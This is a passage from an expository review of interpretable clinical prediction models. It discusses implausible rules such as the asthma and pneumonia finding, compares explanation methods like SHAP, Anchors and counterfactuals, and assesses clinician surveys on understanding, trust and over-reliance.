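Plausible errors are more dangerous when clinicians review a rule because they are harder to notice. More education is associated with a lower risk of dementia, so "more than 17 years of education, normal" looks reasonable on a quick reading. To find the fault, a reader has to work out which patients reach line 3. A doctor who checks only whether each condition changes the predicted risk in the expected direction will approve the rule, and a monotonicity constraint would not rule it out either.

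Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce the force of each beat. Doctors long avoided giving them to patients with weak hearts, reasonably thinking that these patients needed all the force they had. Large trials later showed that several of these drugs, started carefully, reduce deaths among such patients. If a program had learned in the 1980s to recommend them for weak hearts, most cardiologists would have refused the rule on medical grounds, and patients would have lost the benefit.

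### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known implausible rule is harder to place in the table. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract by researchers who worked on the project, describes training several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, and the researchers considered using it on patients. A less accurate model, made up of readable rules, learned from the same data that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

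The more aggressive treatment that Lipton described could produce this pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. With ordinary care, 15% of those with asthma would die, but hospitals send nearly all of them to intensive care, where 5% die. A model trained on these outcomes will correctly predict that patients with asthma are more likely to survive. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can go home, patients with asthma will lose intensive care and their death rate will rise towards 15%.

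The asthma rule therefore correctly predicts outcomes for patients who receive the usual treatment, but it is wrong about who needs that treatment. For a treatment policy, only accuracy about need matters, because the policy changes who gets which treatment. A test on past records would have supported the rule, since those records contain the same pattern.

The researchers deleted the rule, and the objection to it also helped persuade them not to use the neural network on patients. Unlike the rule, the network was unreadable, so they did not know what it had learned and judged it too dangerous to use despite its accuracy. It had been trained on the same data, so it could have picked up the same pattern about asthma, and perhaps others that nobody had thought of.

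A monotonicity constraint might have hidden this warning. If the researchers had specified in advance that asthma can never lower the risk, the program would have left out the asthma condition and produced a list that looked sensible. The records would still have understated the danger to asthma patients who go without intensive care. Any other illness that brings patients extra treatment could have left a similar pattern in the records, and nobody would have objected if doctors had no firm expectation about that illness.

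### When a refusal loses a true finding

Pazzani and colleagues recognise that violations could lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them. They were willing to tolerate violations that were necessary for accuracy, but none were necessary on their data. When a plausible condition predicts as well as an implausible one, the data give no reason to prefer the implausible one, and doctors have good reason to refuse it because they can do so without losing accuracy.

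The decision is harder when removing the condition makes predictions worse on new patients. The pattern is probably not a coincidence, but it could still come from how doctors treated those patients, as with asthma. If an implausible difference between two treatments also appears among new patients in a randomised trial, doctors' choices cannot explain it, so there is much more reason to take it seriously.

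A doctor's reason for refusing a rule also matters. "Asthma patients go straight to intensive care" is a specific claim that researchers can check in the records. The clinician who disputed the MRI hypothesis in the brain-scan survey also gave specific, checkable reasons. "I have never seen that before" is much weaker evidence, since a new finding is always unfamiliar. A willingness score from 0 to 10 records both objections as the same low number.

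Researchers can also compare a model with written guidance instead of individual opinion. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) do this with clinical protocols in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*. This makes the standard explicit, but it still tests only plausibility. When doctors avoided beta-blockers in heart failure, a model that correctly recommended them would have failed a comparison with the protocols of the time.

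A fixed constraint can cause the same problem. FOCL could not add a condition that violated a constraint, however strong the evidence for it. Under the constraint on education, more schooling could only count towards "normal". Yet if highly educated patients can pass brief tests despite decline, a good rule might require a better score from a professor than from someone who left school at 14, which the constraint forbids. Pazzani and colleagues planned to soften it, so that FOCL would use a condition that went against medical expectations only if no other condition was informative enough.

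When clinicians refuse a rule, the patient usually gets the established treatment, so a mistaken refusal does no new harm. But patients continue to go without a better treatment, and can do so for years if nobody follows up the finding. Clinicians can reasonably decline to use an implausible rule while researchers look for a confounding treatment, test the pattern on new data and, if the pattern holds, run a trial.

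## Rules, trees and feature scores shown side by side

Developers of medical prediction models often assume that doctors will find rules and trees clear. According to *A machine learning approach for predicting high risk hospitalized patients with COVID-19*, doctors can understand such models directly and easily, without any specific background. *Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm* describes adding if-then rules to a model of hospital admission partly to increase clinicians' trust in it.

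Two recent hospital studies give reason to doubt this assumption. In each, clinicians saw a rule or tree alongside other explanations of a prediction and gave higher ratings to explanations that listed a score for each patient characteristic. The models predicted which ward patients would deteriorate and which patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed.

### How each explanation is made

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A patient has a fast heart rate and fast breathing. Model A predicts a 90% risk of deterioration for patients with both signs and 10% for everyone else. Model B predicts 90% for patients with at least one sign and 10% for everyone else. Both models predict 90% for this patient.

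An attribution explanation scores each characteristic by its contribution to the prediction. SHAP, a method based on game theory, adds the patient's characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction from adding each one. In model A, adding the fast heart rate first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the risk by 80 points. Its score is therefore +40, as is the score for breathing. Trying every order would take far too long with dozens of characteristics, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical way to calculate the exact scores for models built from many trees.

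A doctor who sees only feature scores doesn't know why each has that value or why adding them makes medical sense, although the scores look complete because they add up to the prediction. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) makes this point with a mortality prediction of 4, which SHAP splits into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2.

Integrated Gradients calculates similar scores for neural networks. It starts from a reference patient, b, and gradually changes all the measurements into those of the real patient, x. The score for measurement i is

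(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the way,

where f is the model's prediction and ∂f/∂xᵢ is how steeply it rises with that measurement. In a smooth version of model A, with a reference patient who has neither sign, both scores are again +40.

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead produces a rule, a short list of conditions that is almost enough by itself to fix the model's prediction. The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It tests every candidate rule on altered copies of the patient, in which the rule's conditions still hold but the other characteristics vary. The rule's precision is the share of copies that keep the original prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%. Among the rules that pass, the program picks the one that applies to the most cases.

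A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would alter a model's prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) developed a method for finding such changes, now called CoMTE, to diagnose problems in supercomputers. For a patient, it would find a similar person in the training data whom the model placed in the other group. It would then copy that person's measurements across, one whole series at a time (all the heart rates, for example), until the prediction changed. Each series is real, but one person's heart rate and another's blood pressure may form a combination that no patient has ever had.

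AraucanaXAI, the method introduced in *Why did AI get this one wrong?*, builds a small decision tree to explain a model's prediction for one patient. It gathers similar patients, generates more like them, records the model's prediction for each, and fits the tree to those predictions. The doctor sees the tree with this patient's path highlighted.

These are the explanations of the two invented models:

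| Explanation | Model A (both signs needed) | Model B (either sign is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients | Heart rate +40, breathing +40 | Heart rate +40, breathing +40 |
| Anchors | IF fast heart rate AND fast breathing, THEN high risk | IF fast heart rate, THEN high risk |
| CoMTE | With a normal heart rate, the risk would be low | With a normal heart rate and normal breathing, the risk would be low |
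| AraucanaXAI | Fast heart rate? Yes. Fast breathing? Yes. High risk | Fast heart rate? Yes. High risk |

The two models have identical feature scores, although a normal heart rate would lower the prediction in model A and leave it unchanged in model B. The rule and the counterfactual show this difference, but they also leave out information. The rule for model B, for example, omits breathing, so a reader could wrongly conclude that breathing doesn't matter.

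*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if a model could be a decision tree of any depth, a rule with less than 100% precision cannot exclude any overall pattern of behaviour, because the exceptions could follow any pattern. The results for SHAP and gradient-based scores are similar. The rules do become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit, so the proof describes the worst case and does not apply to every hospital model.

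A Bayesian network makes predictions itself, so a doctor who looks at it is looking at the model, whereas the other displays are post-hoc explanations. The network consists of circles joined by arrows. Each circle represents a characteristic, such as age, breathing difficulty or hospital admission, and has a table of probabilities that depend on the circles pointing to it.

### Five patients who were all at high risk

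*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution, counterfactual and rule-based explanations in a survey at two US university health systems. Of the 62 people who began the survey, 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. They were 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not give a role.

The model is a neural network that predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 characteristics, many of them measured repeatedly. Brown and colleagues took five patients from the top 5% of predicted risk and altered some of their measurements to raise the predicted risk further. A clinician on the research team checked that the altered cases were realistic and looked high-risk.

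For each patient, participants learned that the model had raised an alarm, studied a table of 13 characteristics, and ranked the five that best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. For one patient, these were:

- Attribution (Integrated Gradients): charts of the patient's measurements over time, with red bars for the scores. The highest bar marked the oxygen given at 25.8 hours after admission, with a score 4.5 standard deviations above the average.
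- Counterfactual (CoMTE): similar charts, with dotted lines for a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure.
- Rule (Anchors): IF lactate was above 1.4 at 20.4 hours, AND at 25.8 hours oxygen was above 21%, the breathing rate above 20 and the heart rate above 92, THEN high risk.

After each explanation, participants could revise their ranking. They also said how far they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, that it had increased their understanding of how the model works, and that they understood the explanation itself. The scale ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The averages were:

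| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Only the last row records something participants did. The others record what they said about themselves, and no question checked whether they were right.

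The differences are small, and all the average ratings lie between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". After adjusting for the patient, the participant's background and the order of the explanations, attribution scored 0.18 points higher than rules on understanding of the model (standard error 0.07). This is equivalent to moving fewer than one answer in five up by one step.

Brown and colleagues asked similar questions again at the end of the survey. Attribution still had the highest averages, but its lead in trust and in both kinds of understanding was no longer statistically significant. For understanding the explanation itself, the gap had narrowed to 0.85 for attribution against 0.82 for rules. Each person answered these final questions once for each type of explanation instead of five times, so a small difference was harder to detect.

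Participants who trusted medical AI more at the start also rated their understanding of the explanations higher, by 0.34 points for each extra point of trust. This estimate is uncertain (p = .047), but it is larger than the 0.22 points by which attribution outscored rules on the same question. People who trust AI more may understand its explanations better, or they may be more willing to say that they do.

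### What the re-ranking shows

The ranking task is the strongest part of the study because participants could claim to have learned something from an explanation and still not change their ranking. They made an average of 0.68 changes per explanation, with a standard deviation of 1.30. If they could make no more than five changes each time, they must have left the ranking unchanged for about 60% or more of the explanations. The form already contained their previous ranking, so leaving it unchanged took no effort.

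A changed ranking shows that an explanation influenced someone, but not that it improved their judgement, because the ranking had no correct answer. A misleading explanation could have produced just as many changes.

The task also suited attribution because participants had to name the most important characteristics, and an attribution explanation lists important characteristics. A rule instead lists conditions that are jointly sufficient. The attribution charts showed the five characteristics with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. They averaged 5.6 characteristics, compared with 3.8 in the counterfactuals, which gave participants more reasons to revise their ranking.

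Presentation may also have helped the attribution explanations, which were charts, while the rules were plain text. But charts cannot be the whole reason attribution was rated higher, because the counterfactuals also used charts and were rated no higher than the rules.

### Comments, length and professional role

The explanations differed more clearly in the written comments than in the ratings. Of 24 comments on attribution, 15 were positive and 5 were negative. Only 5 of 25 comments on rules and 4 of 23 on counterfactuals were positive, and most of the rest were negative or mixed.

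Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) report in *GenFacts* that existing methods for time-series data often generate implausible or unintuitive counterfactuals, so the poor reception may partly reflect the method. The threshold was another weakness, because the counterfactuals showed what would move a patient just below the top 5% of risk, where the patient is still in danger. They also described changes such as "a lower heart rate" without specifying which treatment to give.

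Most participants wanted short explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred to see only the few largest scores, and 32 of 38 preferred to see only the few most important conditions of a rule. Showing only the largest scores is easy, because hiding the small ones doesn't change the others. Shortening a rule is riskier, because Anchors adds a condition only when the rule is not precise enough without it. A rule cut from four conditions to two may no longer be enough to determine the prediction.

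Physicians considered explanations more important than nurses did. Physicians' average rating rose from 1.50 out of 2 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards, while nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often and so have less use for explanations. Nurses and physicians did not differ significantly in trust or in the number of changes in the ranking.

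Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to attribution explanations. The study is evidence that these clinicians liked such explanations, but it could not detect over-reliance. All five patients were chosen because they were at high risk, and participants never saw a false alarm or a patient the model had missed, so any increase in trust was trust in a reasonable prediction. The ratings therefore could not distinguish explanations that helped clinicians judge the model from those that merely persuaded them.

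### Hospital or home in Pavia

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, did include wrong predictions. They recruited ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases. Each doctor judged ten real patients who had come to the same hospital with COVID-19. A model had predicted either "hospital" or "home" for each patient. Orłowska's thesis on the same survey, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (2024), gives further details of the answers.

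The explanations came from two models, a Bayesian network and a black-box model that combines many small trees. *Bayesian Networks in the Management of Hospital Admissions* (Nicora, Catalano and colleagues, 2024) had compared Bayesian networks with black-box models during the pandemic. SHAP and AraucanaXAI each explained the black-box model's prediction. The SHAP display had seven bars, red for characteristics that pushed the prediction towards hospital and blue for those that pushed it towards home.

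After watching a training video, doctors rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision about the patient. Bergomi and colleagues call these understandability and actionability. SHAP had the highest ratings on both, with AraucanaXAI second and the Bayesian network last.

For each patient, doctors also chose the most suitable explanation:

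| Choice | Infectious diseases | Emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 72% | 44% |
| AraucanaXAI | about 25% | 36% |
| Bayesian network | almost none | about 20% |

Overall, SHAP received 58 of the 100 choices. Each column covers 50 choices by only five doctors, so one doctor with a firm preference could shift a column by up to 20 percentage points. The emergency doctors chose SHAP only four more times than trees in their 50 choices.

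The Bayesian network came last even though it was the only display of an actual model. Two doctors completed the survey while thinking aloud, and both struggled with it. One complained that its lines had no visible direction, and the other said, "I have to take a course on this." Even a display that matches the model exactly is of little use to a doctor who cannot read it. Training might have helped, as might a better design, since the complaint about the lines was about how the network was drawn.

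### Clear explanations and helpful ones

Ratings of understandability and actionability tended to rise together. Bergomi and colleagues found overall Spearman correlations above 0.45, where 1 means that two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

Emergency doctors' ratings of the trees were an exception, with a correlation between clarity and helpfulness of 0.17, which is not distinguishable from zero. The emergency doctor who thought aloud also distinguished the two, calling one of the SHAP displays intuitive but unhelpful because "it drags everything to one side".

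After reading several lines of a tree, the other doctor called the explanation intuitively understandable, but moments later could not follow a line about whether difficulty breathing was "less than 0.5". The program stores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so the line means that the patient has no difficulty breathing. Replacing the number with "no" would have solved the problem, but the developers would have had no reason to look for it if they had seen only a high rating.

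A clear tree could also misrepresent the model. For two of the 50 patients, the AraucanaXAI tree gave the opposite prediction to the model it was explaining. SHAP agreed with the model for all 50, as expected, because its scores add up to the model's prediction. However, doctors saw the scores for only seven of about two dozen characteristics.

### Agreement between two raters

Bergomi and colleagues matched the doctors in five pairs with similar experience, one from each specialty, and gave both doctors in a pair the same ten patients. This let them check whether two doctors rated the same explanation alike.

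Counting identical answers would exaggerate their agreement, because some answers match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers that match and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance. Suppose two doctors each call eight of ten explanations clear, and they give the same answer for eight of the ten. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is fairly low given that they agree 80% of the time. The Pavia study used a weighted version that gives partial credit for close ratings, such as a 4 and a 5.

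No pair of doctors reached 0.4, the level Bergomi and colleagues took as moderate agreement, for any of the three explanations. The highest value Orłowska reports is 0.35, for one pair's ratings of how helpful SHAP was. One doctor's opinion that the explanation for patient 3 was clearer than the one for patient 7 was therefore a poor guide to a colleague's opinion.

The doctors may still have agreed about some things despite the low kappas. The researchers calculated kappa separately for each method, so a pair could agree that SHAP was clearer than the Bayesian network and still have a low kappa for both. Kappa is also zero if one doctor gives all ten patients the same rating, as happened in some pairs, even if the other doctor's ratings are all close to that rating. Each pair also combined two specialties, and two emergency doctors might have agreed more often.

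The low values are still a problem for smaller surveys. If developers ask only one doctor about each patient to find out which patients' explanations need improving, the answers will mostly reflect that doctor's preferences.

### What the 86% agreement covers

At the end of each case, doctors said whether they agreed with the prediction. Bergomi and colleagues report that they agreed 86% of the time and interpret this as a sign of over-reliance. The figure covers all 100 answers, half of them about predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong. Orłowska lists the 14 disagreements by type, which makes it possible to separate the two halves:

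| Prediction | Answers | Doctor agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 47 (94%) |
| Wrong, total | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Wrong: "hospital" for a patient sent home | 24 | 21 (88%) |
| Wrong: "home" for a patient who was admitted | 26 | 18 (69%) |

Doctors were more sceptical of the wrong predictions, but they still accepted nearly four in five. They were most sceptical when the model would have sent home a patient the hospital had admitted, which is usually the more dangerous mistake, but they still accepted about seven in ten of those predictions. Two of the ten doctors agreed with every prediction they saw, including five wrong ones each.

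These numbers are worrying, but they don't establish how much the AI influenced the doctors, because the doctors didn't record their own decisions before seeing its prediction. 78% agreement would mean the AI had little effect if they would have made the same choice as the model for 75% of these patients anyway, but a large effect if they would have done so for only 40%.

A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which was not necessarily right. Comments from the think-aloud sessions suggest that some patients were borderline cases on which doctors could reasonably disagree. Nobody established how many of the wrong predictions a doctor could have recognised from the table, so some of the agreement with them may not have been over-reliance.

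The order of the cases may have increased agreement. Every doctor saw five correct predictions and then five wrong ones, because the researchers did not want early mistakes to turn doctors against the explanations. The first five gave doctors good reason to trust the next one. Doctors may also have been tired by then. The emergency doctor who thought aloud spent longer studying the patients once the wrong predictions began, which suggests some doubt, but still agreed with nine of the ten predictions.

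The study also cannot show which explanation was most persuasive, because doctors decided after seeing all three. Orłowska suggests that the clarity of SHAP may encourage doctors to agree with the model, and that the extra effort of reading a tree may prompt them to question it. In the eight cases where doctors correctly rejected "home", they rated the trees as more helpful than SHAP. Eight cases are too few to confirm this idea, but it is worth testing because, if it is right, the explanation doctors like best is not the safest.

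### Why the rules did not win

Trees did well in earlier surveys. All ten practitioners in the HIV study rated the tree above the midpoint of the scale, and five UK clinicians ranked a tree first for explaining decisions about brain scans. Neither survey included attribution explanations, so the results do not contradict each other.

The linear score in the HIV survey was the nearest equivalent to SHAP. It also adds up a contribution from each characteristic, yet practitioners rated it well below the tree. Clinicians may have responded differently to the two formats because the HIV score left the calculation to the doctor, while SHAP displays the finished contributions as bars. The two think-aloud doctors spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP display and more than 30 on each tree.

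The scope of the explanation probably matters more. The earlier trees described a whole policy, so a reader could follow other branches to see what would happen to other patients. In Chicago, Madison and Pavia, each explanation was for one patient, and nobody had to apply it to another. A list of the main reasons is convenient for explaining a single case, and there is no need for the main advantage of a rule, which is that it can be applied to other patients.

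Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite preference when people did have to apply the explanations to new cases. They asked 26 students to predict a model's output for unfamiliar cases or answer "I don't know". The explanations were either Anchors rules or came from LIME, an older method that gives each characteristic a weight. In a task about people's incomes, students who had seen one rule made predictions for 43% of new cases and got all of them right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89%, but almost a third of those were wrong. Twenty-one students preferred the rules. All 26 had studied machine learning, so clinicians might respond differently, but the task gave the students a reason to value knowing when a rule applied.

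Whether a rule is the model itself or only an approximation seems a less likely reason for the ratings. Some physicians care about this, and refused approximate rules for mechanical ventilation. But clinicians cannot tell from a display how closely a rule matches the model, and in Pavia the display of an actual model came last. This fidelity matters a great deal for safe use, even if it has little effect on what clinicians prefer.

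Familiarity fits the evidence better. One Pavia doctor said that emergency doctors think in algorithms, and the emergency doctors chose trees more often than the infectious disease doctors did. Ward staff in the US study probably read charts of heart rate and blood pressure every day, and the attribution explanations only added bars to such charts.

Clinicians may have found the Anchors rules less familiar than the if-then form suggests. Guidelines use medically meaningful thresholds, but Anchors divides each measurement into bands, which the Alan Turing Institute warns can create arbitrary thresholds. In the example rule, a lactate of 1.5 and a heart rate of 93 would satisfy two of the four conditions, although doctors usually consider both values normal. A clinician could reasonably dislike such a rule without disliking rules in general.

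## Studies that test understanding instead of asking about it

Neither the US survey nor the one in Pavia checked whether clinicians who called an explanation understandable had understood it. Other researchers have given participants tasks with right answers and compared their scores with their opinions. Most participants were students or paid online workers, so some of the findings may not hold for clinicians.

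Ratings can differ from test scores in two ways. People who report more understanding may do no better on the test, which a correlation will show. People in general may also overestimate their understanding, but this is harder to establish because a rating is not a forecast of a score. A doctor who rates a rule's clarity at 4 out of 5 and then answers three of five questions correctly has not necessarily overestimated anything. To measure overconfidence, researchers have to ask for a forecast, such as how many answers the doctor expects to get right.

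### Eye scans and six kinds of AI output

The most direct claim that clinicians overestimate their understanding comes from a review of 51 studies of explanations for medical images, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). They write that one of these studies assessed how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output, and that the participants' self-assessments were often too high. They conclude that self-reports systematically overestimate both comprehension and clinical benefit.

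Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists for *Translating the machine*. The interviews concerned an AI that looked for eye damage from cancer drugs in optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina. An interviewer introduced the basic ideas of AI, presented realistic cases, and asked the clinicians to rate their understanding, their trust and their readiness to use such a system.

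The study's abstract mentions no questions with right answers and no gap between ratings and scores. The review gives no figure for the gap, and elsewhere it cites the same study as an example of self-assessment. The claim may still be correct. For their broader conclusion, Ud Din and colleagues cite only one other study, which tracked physicians' eye movements, and where physicians look is weak evidence of what they understand.

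The results in the abstract are mainly about trust. Explanations raised trust when the AI's output agreed with expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, explanations rightly lowered trust among experienced clinicians but had mixed effects among less experienced ones. The clinicians also agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training, which suggests that they were not overconfident about AI in general.

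### Tables, trees and lists

The experiments closest to the HIV survey tested several ways of writing a rule. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave students problems to solve with each format and recorded their accuracy, their speed and their confidence in each answer. One format was the decision table, which sets out the combinations of conditions in columns. The invented drug policy from the start of this reference would look like this:

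| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | impaired | normal | normal | normal |
| Age | any | under 60 | 60 or over | 60 or over |
| Symptoms | any | any | severe | mild |
| Give the drug? | no | yes | yes | no |

The experiment compared decision tables with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several measurements in a weighted sum. Students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, and most also voted them the easiest to use. In this experiment, asking people which format they preferred would have led to the same choice as testing them.

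None of the clinician surveys described so far included a decision table. The format suits small rules, because the table must cover every combination of conditions. For the HIV rule, a full table could have up to 175,692 columns before any merging, one for each end point of the shallower tree.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva et al., 2019) compared a decision tree and a decision list with a neural network. All three were policies for cart pole, a standard test problem in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. Fifteen people received the state of the cart and pole, worked out by hand what each policy would do, and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. The researchers report that participants rated the tree and the list significantly more interpretable than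 the network (p < .001).

Participants rated each policy after trying to use it, which is a better order than the HIV survey's. Silva and colleagues also made the network easier to use by removing its activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, so participants faced much simpler arithmetic than a working network would require. Even so, the result is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how to choose between two readable formats, which is the choice developers of treatment rules usually face.

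Lage and colleagues came closer to that question in their experiment on medicines for aliens. They added lines and new concepts to the rules, and also varied how often a condition reappeared. Repeated conditions slowed people down less, and less consistently, than extra lines or new concepts did. The pattern was similar when the rules recommended meals instead of medicines.

One advantage of the HIV rule, on this evidence, is that it uses the same five measurements in every line and defines no new concepts, so a reader has little to learn before starting. The invented tree with a question about "component 4" would probably be harder, despite having fewer questions. But clinicians' medical knowledge could change this, since a concept that is new to an online worker, such as a Karnofsky score, may be routine for a doctor.

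### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people who can predict a model's output do not necessarily notice when it is wrong. In a series of experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The model added up contributions from features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Each participant saw a version with either two or eight features. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the inputs and the result. The versions made nearly identical predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from the display. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

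Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more inclined than the others to follow the model when it was right. When it made a large mistake, participants who could see its workings corrected it less. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it valued each bathroom as it would in an ordinary home. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded participants and distracted them from how odd the apartment was.

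In the pneumonia case, researchers found the asthma problem because a rule was readable, but their task was different from that of the apartment participants. They were reviewing a model before anyone used it, and could check whether each line made medical sense. The apartment participants were using a model on one case after another. A doctor applying the HIV rule is also using a model this way, and may be so occupied with checking 25 ranges that they miss an unusual feature of the patient.

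In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a further weakness in tests of understanding. Participants saw pictures of meals, along with an AI's explanations of its answers about their fat content. Some explanations gave a general reason based on the ingredients, and others showed similar meals. In one experiment participants predicted the AI's decision (forward prediction), and in the other they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help.

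Neither results from the prediction task nor participants' ratings predicted results on the decision task. When participants made the decisions themselves, they trusted and preferred one explanation, but a different one best helped them recognise the AI's mistakes.

Forward prediction is a good way to detect confusion, because someone who fails it cannot be using the rule as written. But people who pass may still make poor decisions, so researchers who want to know whether a display improves decisions have to measure them directly.

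### Which results hold for clinicians

The evidence from clinicians is strongest for the failure to notice mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure from cases that included chest X-rays. Half of those who saw the AI's diagnosis also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with the heat maps and 2.9 without them.

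The researchers then used models that they had deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and adding heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm, even though the maps often showed evidence of a fault by marking areas unrelated to the disease. This resembles the apartment result, except that showing people the apartment model's workings made them worse at correcting it, while the heat maps merely failed to help.

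One study in the review suggests that clinicians' ratings can help identify unhelpful explanations. As Ud Din and colleagues summarise it, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with progressively more detailed explanations, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand and also became less accurate, so simplifying the display because of these ratings would have been the right decision. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so they would not have helped identify the problem.

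In a study of sore throats, performance moved in the opposite direction to clinicians' ratings of their own understanding. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 clinicians diagnosed streptococcal infections remotely. They first used the Centor score, an established sum of points for signs such as fever and swollen glands, and then one of three versions of an AI system that analysed photographs of the throat. The table gives their average ratings of how well they understood each tool.

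| Decision aid | Perceived understanding |
|---|---|
| Centor score | 5.20 |
| AI with scores for each characteristic | 4.97 |
| AI with similar cases | 4.82 |
| AI with its accuracy statistics | 4.68 |

Clinicians rated the last two versions significantly lower than the Centor score. The difference for the version with characteristic scores was not significant (p = .083), nor were the differences among the three AI versions. Yet clinicians' diagnoses were more accurate with the AI than with the Centor score, so developers who kept the aid that clinicians felt they understood best would have kept the less useful one.

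Part of the improvement could be practice, because everyone used the Centor score first. The two tools also differed in more than their explanations, since the AI had information from the photographs that the score lacked. The ratings may well have been accurate, because clinicians probably did understand a familiar sum of points better than an image classifier, even though the classifier helped them.

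Findings from lay people do not always apply to clinicians. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in August 2026 with Xuhai Xu as lead author. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians were much harder to persuade when an AI's explanation conflicted with their own judgement, and were more likely to use explanations to question their reasoning. Explanations written by a language model still did not make clinicians more accurate than the bare prediction did. Their diagnoses improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the bare prediction, but the difference was not significant.

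So clinicians' medical knowledge gives them some protection against a persuasive explanation, at least when they already have a firm opinion, but it did not protect those in the X-ray experiment well enough. The experiments on tables, trees and lists are weaker evidence about clinicians, because they all tested students or members of the public. It is still unknown whether doctors apply a decision table more accurately than a tree, though this would be easy to test.

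### Why people say they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step account of how a device works and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Many people discovered only while writing that they did not know what happens between turning the key and opening the lock.

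Rozenblit and Keil proposed several reasons why people overestimate their understanding of how devices work. People rarely have to explain a device in full, so they seldom find out what they are missing. They may know what the parts are called and what the device does, and mistake this for knowing how it works. They can also work out a good deal when the device is in front of them, and come to believe they would know it without looking.

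The drop was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge. People were fairly accurate about whether they knew the plot of a film or how to follow a procedure such as baking biscuits. Applying a printed treatment rule to one patient is like following a recipe, so a doctor's confidence about that may be reasonable, but knowing how the rule behaves across patients is more like knowing how a lock works. A doctor who can easily apply the HIV rule might therefore rate it as transparent and still be surprised by its reversals.

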